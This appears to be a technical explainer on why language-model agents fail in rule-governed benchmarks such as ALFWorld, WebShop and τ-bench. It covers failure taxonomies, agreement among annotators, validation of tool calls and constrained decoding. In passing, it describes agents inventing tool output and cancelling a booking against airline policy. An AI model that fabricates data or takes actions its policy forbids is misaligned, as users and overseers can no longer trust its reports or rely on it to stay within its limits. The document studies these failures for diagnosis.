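# Why LLM agents fail in deterministic, rule-governed environments

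## What a deterministic, rule-governed environment is and how an agent acts in it

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with other software, called its environment, such as an airline's booking database, a computer's command line, or a chess program. The model reads a description of a situation and outputs text that names an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a result, which the model reads before it chooses again. An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always gives the same next state and response. It is rule-governed if fixed rules determine which actions are valid, what each one changes, and what completes the task.

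Researchers like such environments because a program can grade the result. For example, it can check whether a booking is cancelled in the database at the end of a run, so nobody has to judge how convincing the conversation sounded. Strong models still fail in these environments, some of them on half the tasks in a benchmark, even though little depends on luck and the agent can read most of the rules or find them out by trying.

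### From task to checked result

A run begins with a task, such as a household chore or a customer's request, and an environment contract. The contract is everything fixed that the agent must respect: the tools it can call, the formats of their arguments, the form of the feedback and of the final answer, and the written policy. The written policy is the set of domain rules in ordinary language, such as when a booking may be cancelled. The tool interface consists of the tools' names, descriptions, argument formats and responses.

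The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment and presents the tools to the model. At each step, the harness gives the model the record so far, and the model outputs text. The harness then searches that text for a tool call or command in the expected format. If it finds one, it submits the call to the environment, which executes it and returns a response, such as a database entry, a new web page or an error message. The harness adds the action and the response to the record. It ends the run when the agent submits its answer, the conversation closes, the environment reaches an end state, or the agent reaches its step limit. A checker, usually a short program, then compares the outcome with the one the task's designers marked as correct.

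Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, put this loop into a few symbols. Let *x* be the task, *C* the contract, *s* a state of the environment, *o* an observation and *a* an action. At step *t* the model has before it the history

$$h_t = (C, x, o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

It produces an action, and the environment answers with a new state and a new observation:

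$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathrm{STEP}(s_t, a_t).$$

Here π_θ is the agent's decision rule, which maps what it has seen to what it does next, and θ stands for the model's weights. The tilde means the action is drawn from a probability distribution, while the equals sign means the next state and observation are computed. A trajectory is the full record of a run, from first observation to last.

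The history does not include the state *s*. The agent has only observations, so even a deterministic environment can surprise the agent, for example with the contents of a closed drawer or the details of an order it has not looked up. The formula also sends the action directly to the environment, but in a working system the harness must first extract the action from the model's text. This extraction can fail even when the model has chosen a good action.

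### What repeats and what does not

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text-based simulation of household chores, is a deterministic environment. It represents each state as a set of facts, for example that the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed. In that state, the command to open the microwave always replaces "closed" with "open" and leaves the other facts unchanged. A command that cannot be carried out gets the reply "Nothing happens", and sending it again in the same state gets the same reply.

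The databases in customer-service benchmarks work the same way. In τ-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, each tool is a Python function that reads or changes a database, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes the database transitions as deterministic. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. Its messages are sampled, so its reply to the same message may differ from run to run. The equals sign in the formula therefore holds for tool calls but not for messages to the customer.

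The agent's own model is the other source of variation. Experimenters usually set its temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero, but this does not make runs identical. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran each task in *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, four times at temperature zero. The agents' scores on pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs, still fell as *k* grew, which could not happen if every run of a task had the same outcome.

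Studies disagree about how often the simulated customer causes failures. Yao and colleagues examined failed airline runs and blamed the customer for at most 4% of them. In the later study, annotators found that the simulated customer made some error in 47% of airline conversations, and an error serious enough to prevent success in 13%. GPT-4.1, the agent in those conversations, failed 44% of airline tasks, so the serious errors would account for about 30% of its failures. The two teams used different models and annotation schemes, and their figures are too far apart to settle how many airline failures the customer causes.

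Most checkers are as deterministic as the databases they inspect, because they compare records or test a condition on the final state. But τ²-bench also permits conditions written in ordinary language, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of a fault, and comparing records cannot show whether these were met.

### The environments and their checks

*Multi²* (2026), a paper on dividing decisions among several agents, gives an example of an ALFWorld task, which is to clean a spatula and put it on the dining table. The agent has to find the spatula, which may mean opening drawers and cabinets, then pick it up, wash it at the sink, carry it to the table and put it down. Its commands follow templates such as "take X from Y". The environment can also supply a list of admissible actions, those it will accept in its present state, though not every harness shows that list to the model. The goal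 of each task is a logical condition on the final state. *NeSyPr* (2025), a study of planning for household agents, reproduces the notation for a heating task, whose goal is met if some egg is hot and is in some garbage can. The agent can use any egg and reach that state by any route. Under the usual success rate, it gets no partial credit for putting a cold egg in the can.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. In a task that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, use as their example, a shopper wants black-and-blue sneakers that cope with rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent can search only on the search page; everywhere else it clicks on buttons, to open a product, choose a colour or buy. Pages and search engine are deterministic. Buying ends the run and triggers the score,

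$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matched attributes} + \text{matched options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{required attributes} + \text{required options} + 1},$$

where the factor in front lowers the score for a product of the wrong type. The sneaker task has two required attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price, so a pair with hard soles that meets the other demands scores 3/4. Under the stricter success rate, which counts only a score of exactly 1, the same purchase is a failure. A different pair from the one the task's writer had in mind can still succeed, provided it fits the description.

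AgentBench is a suite of agent tasks that includes ALFWorld and WebShop and adds two environments closer to office work. In the operating-system tasks, the agent types commands into a Linux shell. A typical task is to count the files with a given extension under a given directory, and the checker compares the agent's number with the correct one. The database tasks, called DBBench, require queries in the database language SQL. To answer a question about a table, the agent must submit an exact value or list through a separate answer tool. Xu and colleagues note that a natural-language explanation in place of the value or list has the wrong format. For tasks that insert, update or delete rows, the checker compares a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the table's contents.

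In AppWorld, an agent operates several simulated everyday apps through their APIs. For example, a task might be to look up in one app how much the user owes a friend, then pay that amount in another. Tests written for the task then check the apps' data for the change the user requested and for any unrequested changes.

In chess, the state is the position plus a little history (castling rights, the last pawn move, repetitions), and an action is a move in standard notation. For a puzzle such as "mate in one", a program only needs to check whether the move is legal and gives checkmate. A whole game adds an opponent, and it is deterministic for the agent only if the opponent always answers the same position with the same move. Other text games resemble ALFWorld in that the agent types commands, the map is hidden, and the game engine computes a score or end condition.

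The τ-bench family comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The original version has a retail and an airline domain, each with a database, a set of tools, a written policy and a simulated customer. In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent should make exactly one write call (a tool call that changes the database), to return the bottle. Read calls, which only fetch information, carry no penalty. The score is 1 if the final database matches the result of that write call and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64; otherwise it is 0.

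τ²-bench added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools as well. John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent cannot touch the phone, so it has to talk the customer through both repairs, and the task counts as solved if the phone's service status is "connected" at the end. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 such tasks by combining small faults and kept 114 for the benchmark.

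Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 release, added voice conversations, repairs to the older tasks and a banking domain with 698 internal documents. The agent can learn about some of its tools only from these documents. Resolving a disputed card payment may mean finding the right policy, freezing the card, opening the dispute and issuing a temporary credit, in that order. The checker looks at the resulting database. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged version of the benchmark, has 375 tasks across the four domains. According to Sierra, the best model at release solved 25.5% of the banking tasks, while leading models routinely exceeded 80% in the other three domains. Scores from the older airline set need some care because 24 of its 50 tasks have known faults, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton's agent leaderboard.

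### A cancellation from request to check

The airline domain supplies an example that is useful well beyond this one benchmark. A customer asks to cancel a booking. The policy, in the wording of τ²-bench, permits this only if at least one of four conditions holds:

- the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the booking is in business class;
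- the customer has travel insurance and it covers the reason for cancelling.

If any part of the trip has already been flown, the agent may not cancel it and must transfer the customer to a human. The agent must also get the customer's ID, the booking number and the reason, list the details of what it is about to do, and wait for an explicit yes.

The tool that cancels reservations, `cancel_reservation`, is much simpler. *GRADUS* (2026), a paper on recovering an environment's rules as lessons for agents, lists one required argument for it, the reservation ID. The code checks none of the four conditions. The tool is permissive, meaning that it runs any well-formed call, and the policy document explicitly states that the agent must check the conditions itself.

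Yao and colleagues give an example of a correct run in which a customer called Mia Li first asks to change a flight so that it goes to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent makes a read call for reservation JK9O19, which returns a basic economy ticket booked at 18:00 on 14 May 2024. The policy document gives the current time as 15:00 on 15 May. Basic economy flights cannot be changed, so the agent has to refuse the request, but the booking is 21 hours old, which satisfies the first condition for cancelling. The agent explains this and offers to cancel the reservation and book a new flight. The customer asks it to just cancel. The agent calls `cancel_reservation` with JK9O19 only after this reply, and the response shows the booking with the status "cancelled".

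In the notation above, the read call leaves the state unchanged and adds one observation to the history. The message to the customer is also an action, and its result is the customer's reply. The write call is the only step that changes the database. For a task that ends there, the checker compares the final database with a copy in which JK9O19 is cancelled and everything else is unchanged. Most of what made the run correct (comparing two timestamps, noticing the ticket class, asking before acting) does not appear in the write call, which consists of a tool name and six characters.

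Whether the conditions hold also depends on what the agent has done earlier in the run. *GRADUS* gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel an uninsured economy booking, made more than 24 hours ago, because of a change of plans. None of the four conditions holds, so the agent must refuse. If the customer first pays for an upgrade to business class, the third condition holds and the agent may cancel the same booking. An agent that reads the policy as a fixed list of cancellable bookings will miss this. The agent has to apply the rules to the current state, and it may have to look for a permitted action that would make the request permissible.

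### Two scores that do not seem to belong together

Xu and colleagues tested many models in these environments. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, and by GPT 5.5, a much larger commercial model that OpenAI has since replaced. Neither model used the improved harness that the researchers propose later in the study.

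| Environment | Step limit | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 50 | 43.1 | 93.6 |
| WebShop | 20 | 34.5 | 75.1 |
| Operating system (AgentBench) | 16 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Database (AgentBench) | 15 | 59.3 | 67.7 |
| AppWorld | 50 | 36.8 | not tested |
| Airline (τ-bench) | 200 | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| Retail (τ-bench) | 200 | 79.2 | 72.5 |
| Telecom (τ²-bench) | 200 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

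The small model's lead on airline and retail means little because those test sets have only 20 and 40 tasks. It is more interesting that the small model does about as well there at all, since it trails by fifty points on household chores. A stronger model does not eliminate the failures everywhere, as GPT 5.5 solved fewer than half of the operating-system tasks.

General ability explains part of this. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model of the same family, solved 89.0% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 43.1% for Qwen3.5-4B. But the smaller model's result is hard to attribute to weak reasoning alone, because it scored 74.0% on problems from the February round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a demanding competition for secondary-school students. The comparison is loose, since a mathematics problem requires one final answer and ALFWorld requires a series of commands that each depend on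 the last. Even so, the ALFWorld commands are short, their effects never vary, and the tasks are chores as simple as washing a spatula and putting it on a table.

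## How failed runs are classified

Researchers read the trajectories of failed runs and sort them by what went wrong, because engineers cannot tell what to repair from a success rate. An agent whose commands never reached the environment scores 0, and so does an agent that cleaned a spatula but left it in the sink.

### Four categories in a fixed order

Xu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an older model of about the same size as Qwen3.5-4B, and arrived at four categories.

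An action-realisation failure occurs when the model intends a plausible action but does not submit it in a form the environment can execute. The model may write a command, a query or its final answer as ordinary text instead of calling a tool. It may also call a function that does not exist, or make a call with malformed data, a missing argument or an argument of the wrong type. In the database tasks, the category also includes SQL that the database rejects for its form, such as a query with an unquoted column name that contains a space.

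In a contract mismatch, the agent's call runs, but the agent chose the wrong tool, made the call out of order or misunderstood an argument. For example, the agent calls the tool that ends the run instead of the one that submits an answer, or it skips a required intermediate step. The database agent that submits an explanation where the checker requires an exact value also belongs here, because its call is well formed.

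Trajectory degeneration covers runs in which most actions are valid but the agent makes no progress. The agent repeats an action until it reaches the step limit, moves back and forth between two places, or keeps going while the environment returns "Nothing happens". Xu and colleagues also include runs in which the agent settles on a bad strategy early and sticks to it, for example by searching the shop once and buying without comparing products.

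All remaining failures count as residual reasoning errors. In these runs, the agent largely followed the protocol but filtered on the wrong condition, picked the wrong object or miscalculated.

Annotators test the categories in this order and stop at the first that fits, so that they classify a run by what first went wrong and not by its later effects. For example, if the environment never receives an agent's calls, nothing the agent tries has any effect, and the run can easily end in repetition. Labelling that run as degeneration would record the repetition but not the undelivered calls that led to it.

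The order follows the stages of the loop, starting with the model's text, then the call, then the whole run. When an error occurs doesn't affect its rank, so a malformed call at step 30 outranks a poor strategy adopted at step 2. Xu and colleagues describe the label as the "earliest dominant bottleneck". By that description, an annotator can disregard a malformed call that the agent corrected at once, because it wasn't dominant. The written conditions are stricter, since a single instance of an error is enough to meet them.

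A language model reads each failed trajectory and proposes a category, and human reviewers check every proposal. All four categories occurred, and the most common one differed between environments. A later experiment gives a rough idea of the differences. The researchers built a harness with separate repair layers for the different categories, then removed one layer at a time. Without the layer that detects loops and stalled progress, the same model solved 86.5% fewer ALFWorld tasks, while removing any other layer reduced the number solved by 1%. In the operating-system tasks, the model solved 59.6% fewer tasks without the layer that checks and repairs actions, and 14.1% fewer without any one of the others. In retail, removing any one layer reduced the number of tasks solved by between 15.9% and 17.5%.

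These figures measure the effect of repairs, not the share of failed runs in each category. A loop detector may also fix runs that began with an unreadable action. The figures also cover only one small model. GPT 5.5 fails so few ALFWorld tasks that its remaining failures could have a quite different mix of categories.

### Schemes that divide failures differently

An agent can make a correct call and then disregard the response. To study this, Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, wrote 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a planted value that differs from what the model may remember from training. For instance, it might give a share price of $247.83 where the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 are control questions that the model should answer directly. There are four failure labels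 for tool use:

- tool skipped: no valid call was executed;
- result ignored: the call ran, but the answer does not reflect the returned value;
- output fabricated: the answer contains invented data that the tool did not return;
- unnecessary call: the model used a tool on a control question.

Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, using the tool and its result correctly in 86.3% of the tasks that needed one. The labels reveal differences between models with similar scores. GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3.6-27B both scored about 79%, but GPT-5.4-Mini skipped the tool in 14.2% of tasks and ignored the result in 5.5%, while Qwen3.6-27B skipped it in 19.9% and ignored the result in only 0.7%. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 77.7% of the control questions, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B never called one on them.

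Under Xu and colleagues' four-way scheme, an ignored or invented value would usually count as a residual reasoning error, a category that Soni subdivides. Their category of trajectory degeneration has no counterpart in *ToolFailBench*, where the model gets one chance to call a tool and then writes its answer. *ToolFailBench* also counts an unnecessary read call as a failure, which τ-bench does not penalise.

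Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort failures into ten categories in three groups. The reasoning group covers missing, invented or overlooked information, and instructions the agent did not follow. The control-flow group covers stopping too early, continuing after the task is done, and repeating steps without progress. The action group covers an action that contradicts the agent's stated intention, an incorrect tool call, and a call that fails while running. Their program, AgentScope, converts the trajectory into a graph of steps and has a language model check the graph for each category separately. It keeps every suspected failure as a candidate until the end, then selects the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome, even if it is not the earliest.

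Both schemes need a judge to interpret text. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing labels from logs. In its game, two agents sort objects into bins. Each agent knows only some of the rules about where the objects belong and can reach only some of the bins. A script compares each action with the logged state and the rules the agent knows to determine whether an object was in the bin the agent named, whether the agent could reach it, and whether the agent shared a fact that its partner already had.

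The script always assigns the same labels to the same log, so annotators cannot disagree. However, the label definitions themselves involve interpretation. The script assigns "wrong rule understanding" when an agent misplaces an object although it could have worked out the right place. Such a move is an avoidable mistake, but the agent may have understood the rule and lost track of the objects.

Peng and colleagues label individual actions rather than whole runs, and they include actions from successful games. Their results show why counting errors does not identify a cause. Agents that could both ask for and share information made rule errors in 28.2% of their steps and won 58.7% of games. Agents that could not communicate made rule errors in 27.4% of their steps but won 84.7% of games, largely by trying bins until the game accepted one. A wrong placement in this game uses up a turn but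 has little other effect.

### One failed run under four schemes

Suppose an agent has to answer a question about a database table. It works out a correct query but writes the call to the query tool as plain text in its message. The harness finds no tool call, so nothing runs. The agent writes much the same text again, and after 15 steps the run ends without an answer.

Xu and colleagues use a case like this to explain their priority order, and Soni's instructions to the judges cover it explicitly. The table's labels for the other two schemes follow from the published definitions.

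| Scheme | Label | Change it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | action-realisation failure | make the harness recognise calls written as text, or return a message that explains the format |
| Soni | tool skipped | change the prompt or the training so that the model calls tools when it needs them |
| Bi and colleagues | action contradicts intention, or repeated steps | make the model carry out what it planned, or add a loop detector |
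| Peng and colleagues | invalid action, once per step | correct the output format or raise the limit on output length |

The "tool skipped" label is accurate, since no call ran, but it also covers models that refused to answer or never tried to use a tool. If a model wrote its call as plain text, urging it to use its tools would only produce more plain-text calls. Soni encountered a related problem with two models that had no executed calls on the tasks that needed them, and left both out of the main ranking. For one of them, Mistral-7B, the software that extracts calls from the model's text may have been partly responsible.

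This run fits at least two of the scheme's ten categories. The agent intended to run a query and did not, which is a mismatch between intention and action, and it also repeated itself without progress. If the run is classified as repetition, the engineer adds a loop detector. A detector that only tells the agent to try something else may lead it to write a different query, again as plain text. The practical argument for choosing the mismatch, which is the earlier cause, is that the agent would have had nothing to repeat if the harness had executed the first call.

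Peng and colleagues' script would record 15 format errors and leave the engineer to decide the cause. That is easy here because the log contains nothing else. But their label "invalid action" also includes output that exceeds the length limit, so the engineer would still have to open the log to find out which problem occurred.

### Overlap and the effect of the order

The four categories of Xu and colleagues overlap as defined. An agent that buys the first product it finds fits both contract mismatch, because it submitted prematurely, and trajectory degeneration, because it searched once and bought without comparing. The categories also don't clearly cover breaches of the written policy. For example, an agent that cancels an uninsured economy booking against the airline's rules has called the right tool with a valid argument. The run would be a residual reasoning error, unless the annotator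 treats the policy as part of the calling protocol.

How much the priority order matters depends on how many runs meet the conditions of several categories. Let *A*, *M* and *D* be the sets of failed runs that meet the conditions for action-realisation failure, contract mismatch and trajectory degeneration, and let *N* be the number of failed runs. The reported counts are then

$$N_A = |A|, \quad N_M = |M \setminus A|, \quad N_D = |D \setminus (A \cup M)|, \quad N_R = N - |A \cup M \cup D|,$$

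where the backslash means "but not in" and *N_R* is the number of residual reasoning errors. Suppose that, of 100 failed runs, 40 contain an unexecutable call, 50 contain a loop, 30 of these contain both, and none has a contract mismatch. Testing for unexecutable calls first gives 40 action-realisation failures and 20 cases of degeneration. Testing for loops first gives 10 and 50. An engineer would draw opposite conclusions about what to repair first from the same runs.

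The residual count is 40 under both orders because it contains only the runs that meet none of the other conditions. A run with both a serious reasoning error and a malformed call therefore never counts as a reasoning failure, so the residual count is a minimum for how often poor reasoning contributed. Xu and colleagues argue that many failures arise at the interface between model and environment. Their labels support this by showing that those runs had interface problems, but they cannot establish that the runs would have succeeded without them.

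The order of checks also affects classification in *ToolFailBench*. One of its two model judges follows a decision tree that checks for invented data before checking whether the answer reflects the returned value, so it classifies an answer with both faults as fabrication. The same judge counts a call to the wrong tool as a skipped tool, whereas the rule-based classifier looks only for an executed call.

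### Do annotators agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's κ or, for more than two annotators, Fleiss' κ. Both correct for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Soni's rule-based classifier and two model judges reached 0.69 overall, with 0.78 for skipped tools and 0.53 for ignored results. For unnecessary calls, κ was only 0.23 although the raters agreed in 95% of cases. Most models almost never make such calls, so raters who always answered "no" would agree nearly as often.

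Annotators seem to agree better on where a run went wrong than on what kind of error it was. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators of τ²-bench runs reached a κ of 0.91 on the critical step, but their agreement on its category was "fair", which conventionally means a κ between 0.2 and 0.4. On longer runs with more code, κ for the step fell to 0.67, and agreement on the category was again fair.

*CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, had the opposite result. Before discussing their differences, annotators agreed on the step in 85.8% of cases and on the top-level category in 94.6%. These are raw percentages, not κ values, and broad categories are easier to agree on than narrow ones. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, three trained annotators labelled 50 runs. They matched the source of the risk in 82% to 86% of runs, but the final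 failure category in only 60% to 72%. The paper attributes the difference to failure categories with similar meanings.

These results favour a scheme with four broad categories over one with ten, at least for consistency. But reviewers in Xu and colleagues' protocol check a model's proposals instead of labelling runs independently, so it yields no comparable figure. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, used a similar procedure but measured agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, two people reviewed each complete trajectory, and their κ ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Some of that agreement may come from both reviewers having read the same draft.

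The human check is needed because a model can misidentify what made a run fail. Bi and colleagues inserted errors into successful runs to make them fail, so they knew the cause of each failure. When GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, read the whole trajectory at once, it identified the correct step in 3.6% of the runs and the correct category in 18.2%. With AgentScope's separate checks, it reached 31.4% for steps and 45.9% for categories, though the category figure is generous because a run counts as correct if any predicted category matches. Newer models may well do better.

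### Choosing one cause

Annotators can also disagree about which step caused a failure because their definitions differ. *TRAJDEBUG* defines the critical step as the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure, excluding mistakes the agent later corrected. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a similar definition, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instead defines the root cause as the first step at which the failure becomes visible. If an agent copies a wrong figure at step 5 and the error first becomes visible in a report at step 40, annotators would choose step 5 under the first two definitions and step 40 under the third.

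Bi and colleagues examine a run in which the choice is difficult, taken from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs whose annotators generally marked the first mistake. In this run they marked step 4, where a web-browsing agent retrieved a page of search results but extracted no details from it. Bi and colleagues regard that as a reasonable intermediate step. Around steps 11 and 15, the agent repeatedly clicked the same page without learning anything, even after another agent had given it more precise instructions. A content filter then blocked a request and ended the run. An engineer could reasonably work on the extraction, the loop or the filter, but fixing only one of them might not have been enough for the run to succeed.

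The same difference in definition affects AgentScope's measured accuracy. On the part of Who&When that comes from automatically generated agent systems, the GPT-5.1 version matched the marked step exactly in 25.4% of runs and came within three steps in 65.9%. Many of the predictions that Bi and colleagues reviewed identified a later step in the same chain of errors. Three steps is a wide margin because these runs are fairly short, but a simple count of mismatches would still overstate how often AgentScope misdiagnosed the failure.

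Voting also leaves the root cause of some failures undecided. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models each named the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, about half, and two of the three models agreed on another 346. People had to decide the remaining 384.

Alternatively, a failed run can be given more than one label. *PrefixGuard* (2026) applied overlapping labels to 500 failed runs, 125 of them from τ²-bench. It also labelled errors from which the agent recovered, but did not treat them as the cause of the failure. *AgentRx* stores an ordered list of each run's failures, with the step, category and reason for each, and marks one as critical. For the database run above, the list would contain the unexecuted call at the first step, marked as critical, followed by the repetition. Someone using a different definition of the cause, or a different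 priority order, could recount the categories from these lists without rereading the trajectories.

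## From intention to executable action

An agent's action has to pass several checks before it has any effect. The harness has to find a tool call in the model's text, parse it, and compare it with the tool's schema, the formal list of the tool's arguments and their types. The environment then checks whether its current state allows the action. The table shows how an action can fail at each check, using as examples cancelling Mia Li's reservation, JK9O19, and making a chess move.

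| Check | Failing output | Corrected output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text contains a call | I will now cancel reservation JK9O19. | `cancel_reservation({"reservation_id": "JK9O19"})` |
| The call parses | `cancel_reservation({"reservation_id": "JK9O19")` | `cancel_reservation({"reservation_id": "JK9O19"})` |
| The tool exists | `cancel_booking({"reservation_id": "JK9O19"})` | `cancel_reservation({"reservation_id": "JK9O19"})` |
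| The arguments fit the schema | `cancel_reservation({})` | `cancel_reservation({"reservation_id": "JK9O19"})` |
| The named object exists | `cancel_reservation({"reservation_id": "JK9019"})` | `cancel_reservation({"reservation_id": "JK9O19"})` |
| The action is admissible now | `make_move d5e4` | `make_move d4e4` |

The second row lacks a closing brace, so it is not valid JSON, the text format most tool calls use. In the fifth row, the agent wrote a zero instead of the letter O. The schema requires only a string, so both versions pass validation, and the error appears when the tool searches the database.

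The chess move d5e4 comes from an error message in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models play whole games through tools. The notation gives the starting square and then the destination. The move is illegal because Black's piece on d5 is a pawn, which can move diagonally only to capture, and e4 is empty. Black's rook on d4 can move to e4, so changing one character to make the move d4e4 would make it legal.

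A program can run the first four checks using only the model's text and the list of tools. For example, *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for agents with long lists of tools, uses fixed rules to test that the function exists, that the call has every required argument and no unknown ones, and that each value has the declared type. The last two checks depend on the state, and their failures are harder to interpret. A model that writes d5e4 may have mistyped a sound rook move or misread the board.

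A tool call can pass every check and still fail to run as intended. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) defines a changed call as one whose receiver executes something other than what the call denotes. For example, a Linux shell can replace an unquoted search pattern containing an asterisk with a list of matching file names before it starts the search command.

### How often a rejected call had the right content

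A rejected call has no effect, so a log of rejections does not show whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tests this by replacing an environment's original tools with variants, including one that merges separate tools, and scoring the same episodes in two ways. Under the first scoring, the environment rejects calls that do not fit the new tools, while under the second it executes each such call as the corresponding original action.

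With fully merged tools, the second scoring raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate by 69 percentage points and the smaller Qwen3-4B's by 38. The environment had rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, typically because the model used the name of an original tool. These models often selected the right action but called it by the wrong name. Because the researchers had deliberately altered the interface, the 66% figure does not show how often calls fail with ordinary tools.

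Rejecting such calls sometimes works better than accepting them. In one of the other variants, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the environment rejected its invalid calls and let it retry. A call with the wrong form can have the wrong content too, and a retry gives the model a chance to correct both.

The harness can also make models less likely to stop without submitting an action. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, used to have a language model extract the chosen move from free-text answers to its chess puzzles. After an outside audit in October 2026, it gave the tested models a tool for submitting the move, and its new harness prompts a model to continue if it stops before using the tool.

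### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls while the model is writing them. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software holds a grammar, which it can compile from a tool's schema, and determines which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, with some letters changed,

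$$P_G(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = \frac{P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[w_t \in V_G(w_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_G(w_{<t})} P(v \mid w_{<t}).$$

Here *w_t* is the token at position *t*, *w_{<t}* is the output so far, *P* is the model's own probability given the prompt and any reasoning, and *V_G* is the set of tokens the grammar *G* allows next. The indicator **1** equals 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for all others. *Z_t* is the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens.

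Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to the token that opens a tool call and 0.3 to "I", which would begin an ordinary sentence. Once it has opened a call, it completes the right one with probability 0.8. Without constraints, its chance of making the right call is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The grammar rules out "I", so *Z*, the total probability of the permitted tokens, is 0.7 at the first step, and the chance rises to 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer, constrained decoding cannot lower that answer's probability, because it divides the probability by a product of numbers no greater than 1.

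But the chance of a wrong call that fits the grammar also rises, in this example from 0.14 to 0.2. This matters more for an agent than for a model answering exam questions, because a well-formed call with the wrong reservation number may cancel somebody's flight. If the agent instead writes a sentence without a call, the database stays unchanged and the agent can try again.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling functions. Without constrained decoding, one model's output fitted the schema on all 14 tasks, and the other four models' output fitted it on 11 or 13. With constrained decoding, the output of all five fitted it on every task.

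The content improved where the mistake was in the format. Two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", and the grammar forced them to write numbers, which were correct. Another task required a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without constraints, because the schema required at least one call but did not specify which. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one of the two constraint systems, but the body of its email consisted of the numbers 1 to 5. The tasks are few and the models very small, but a schema cannot supply an email's content for a model of any size.

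### Whether constraints impair reasoning

Several studies have found that models reason worse when they must write in a strict format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that models under three billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, which they must then fit into field names and quoted strings. It warns that this can produce a wrong answer in a valid schema. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) traces the problem to *Z_t*. When the model gives allowed tokens little probability, the grammar pushes it onto a continuation it would rarely have chosen, and these distortions add up over the output. The paper proposes having the model write an unconstrained draft first, then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.24%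 to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss of accuracy under output constraints to unequal comparisons, in which the constrained model also received a different prompt or had to reason inside the required format. They held both factors constant in a task that asks for the last letters of several names. Each model first reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer from that reasoning, with or without constraints. Constraints raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside a JSON field, its accuracy averaged 77% and varied widely between prompts and runs.

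Despite their disagreement, both positions favour letting the model reason in ordinary text and constraining only what follows. For an agent, that means applying the grammar only to the tool call. The experiments used puzzles and mathematics problems with open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show whether constraints would reduce a much larger model's performance over a long run of tool calls.

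### Why a grammar does not guarantee an admissible action

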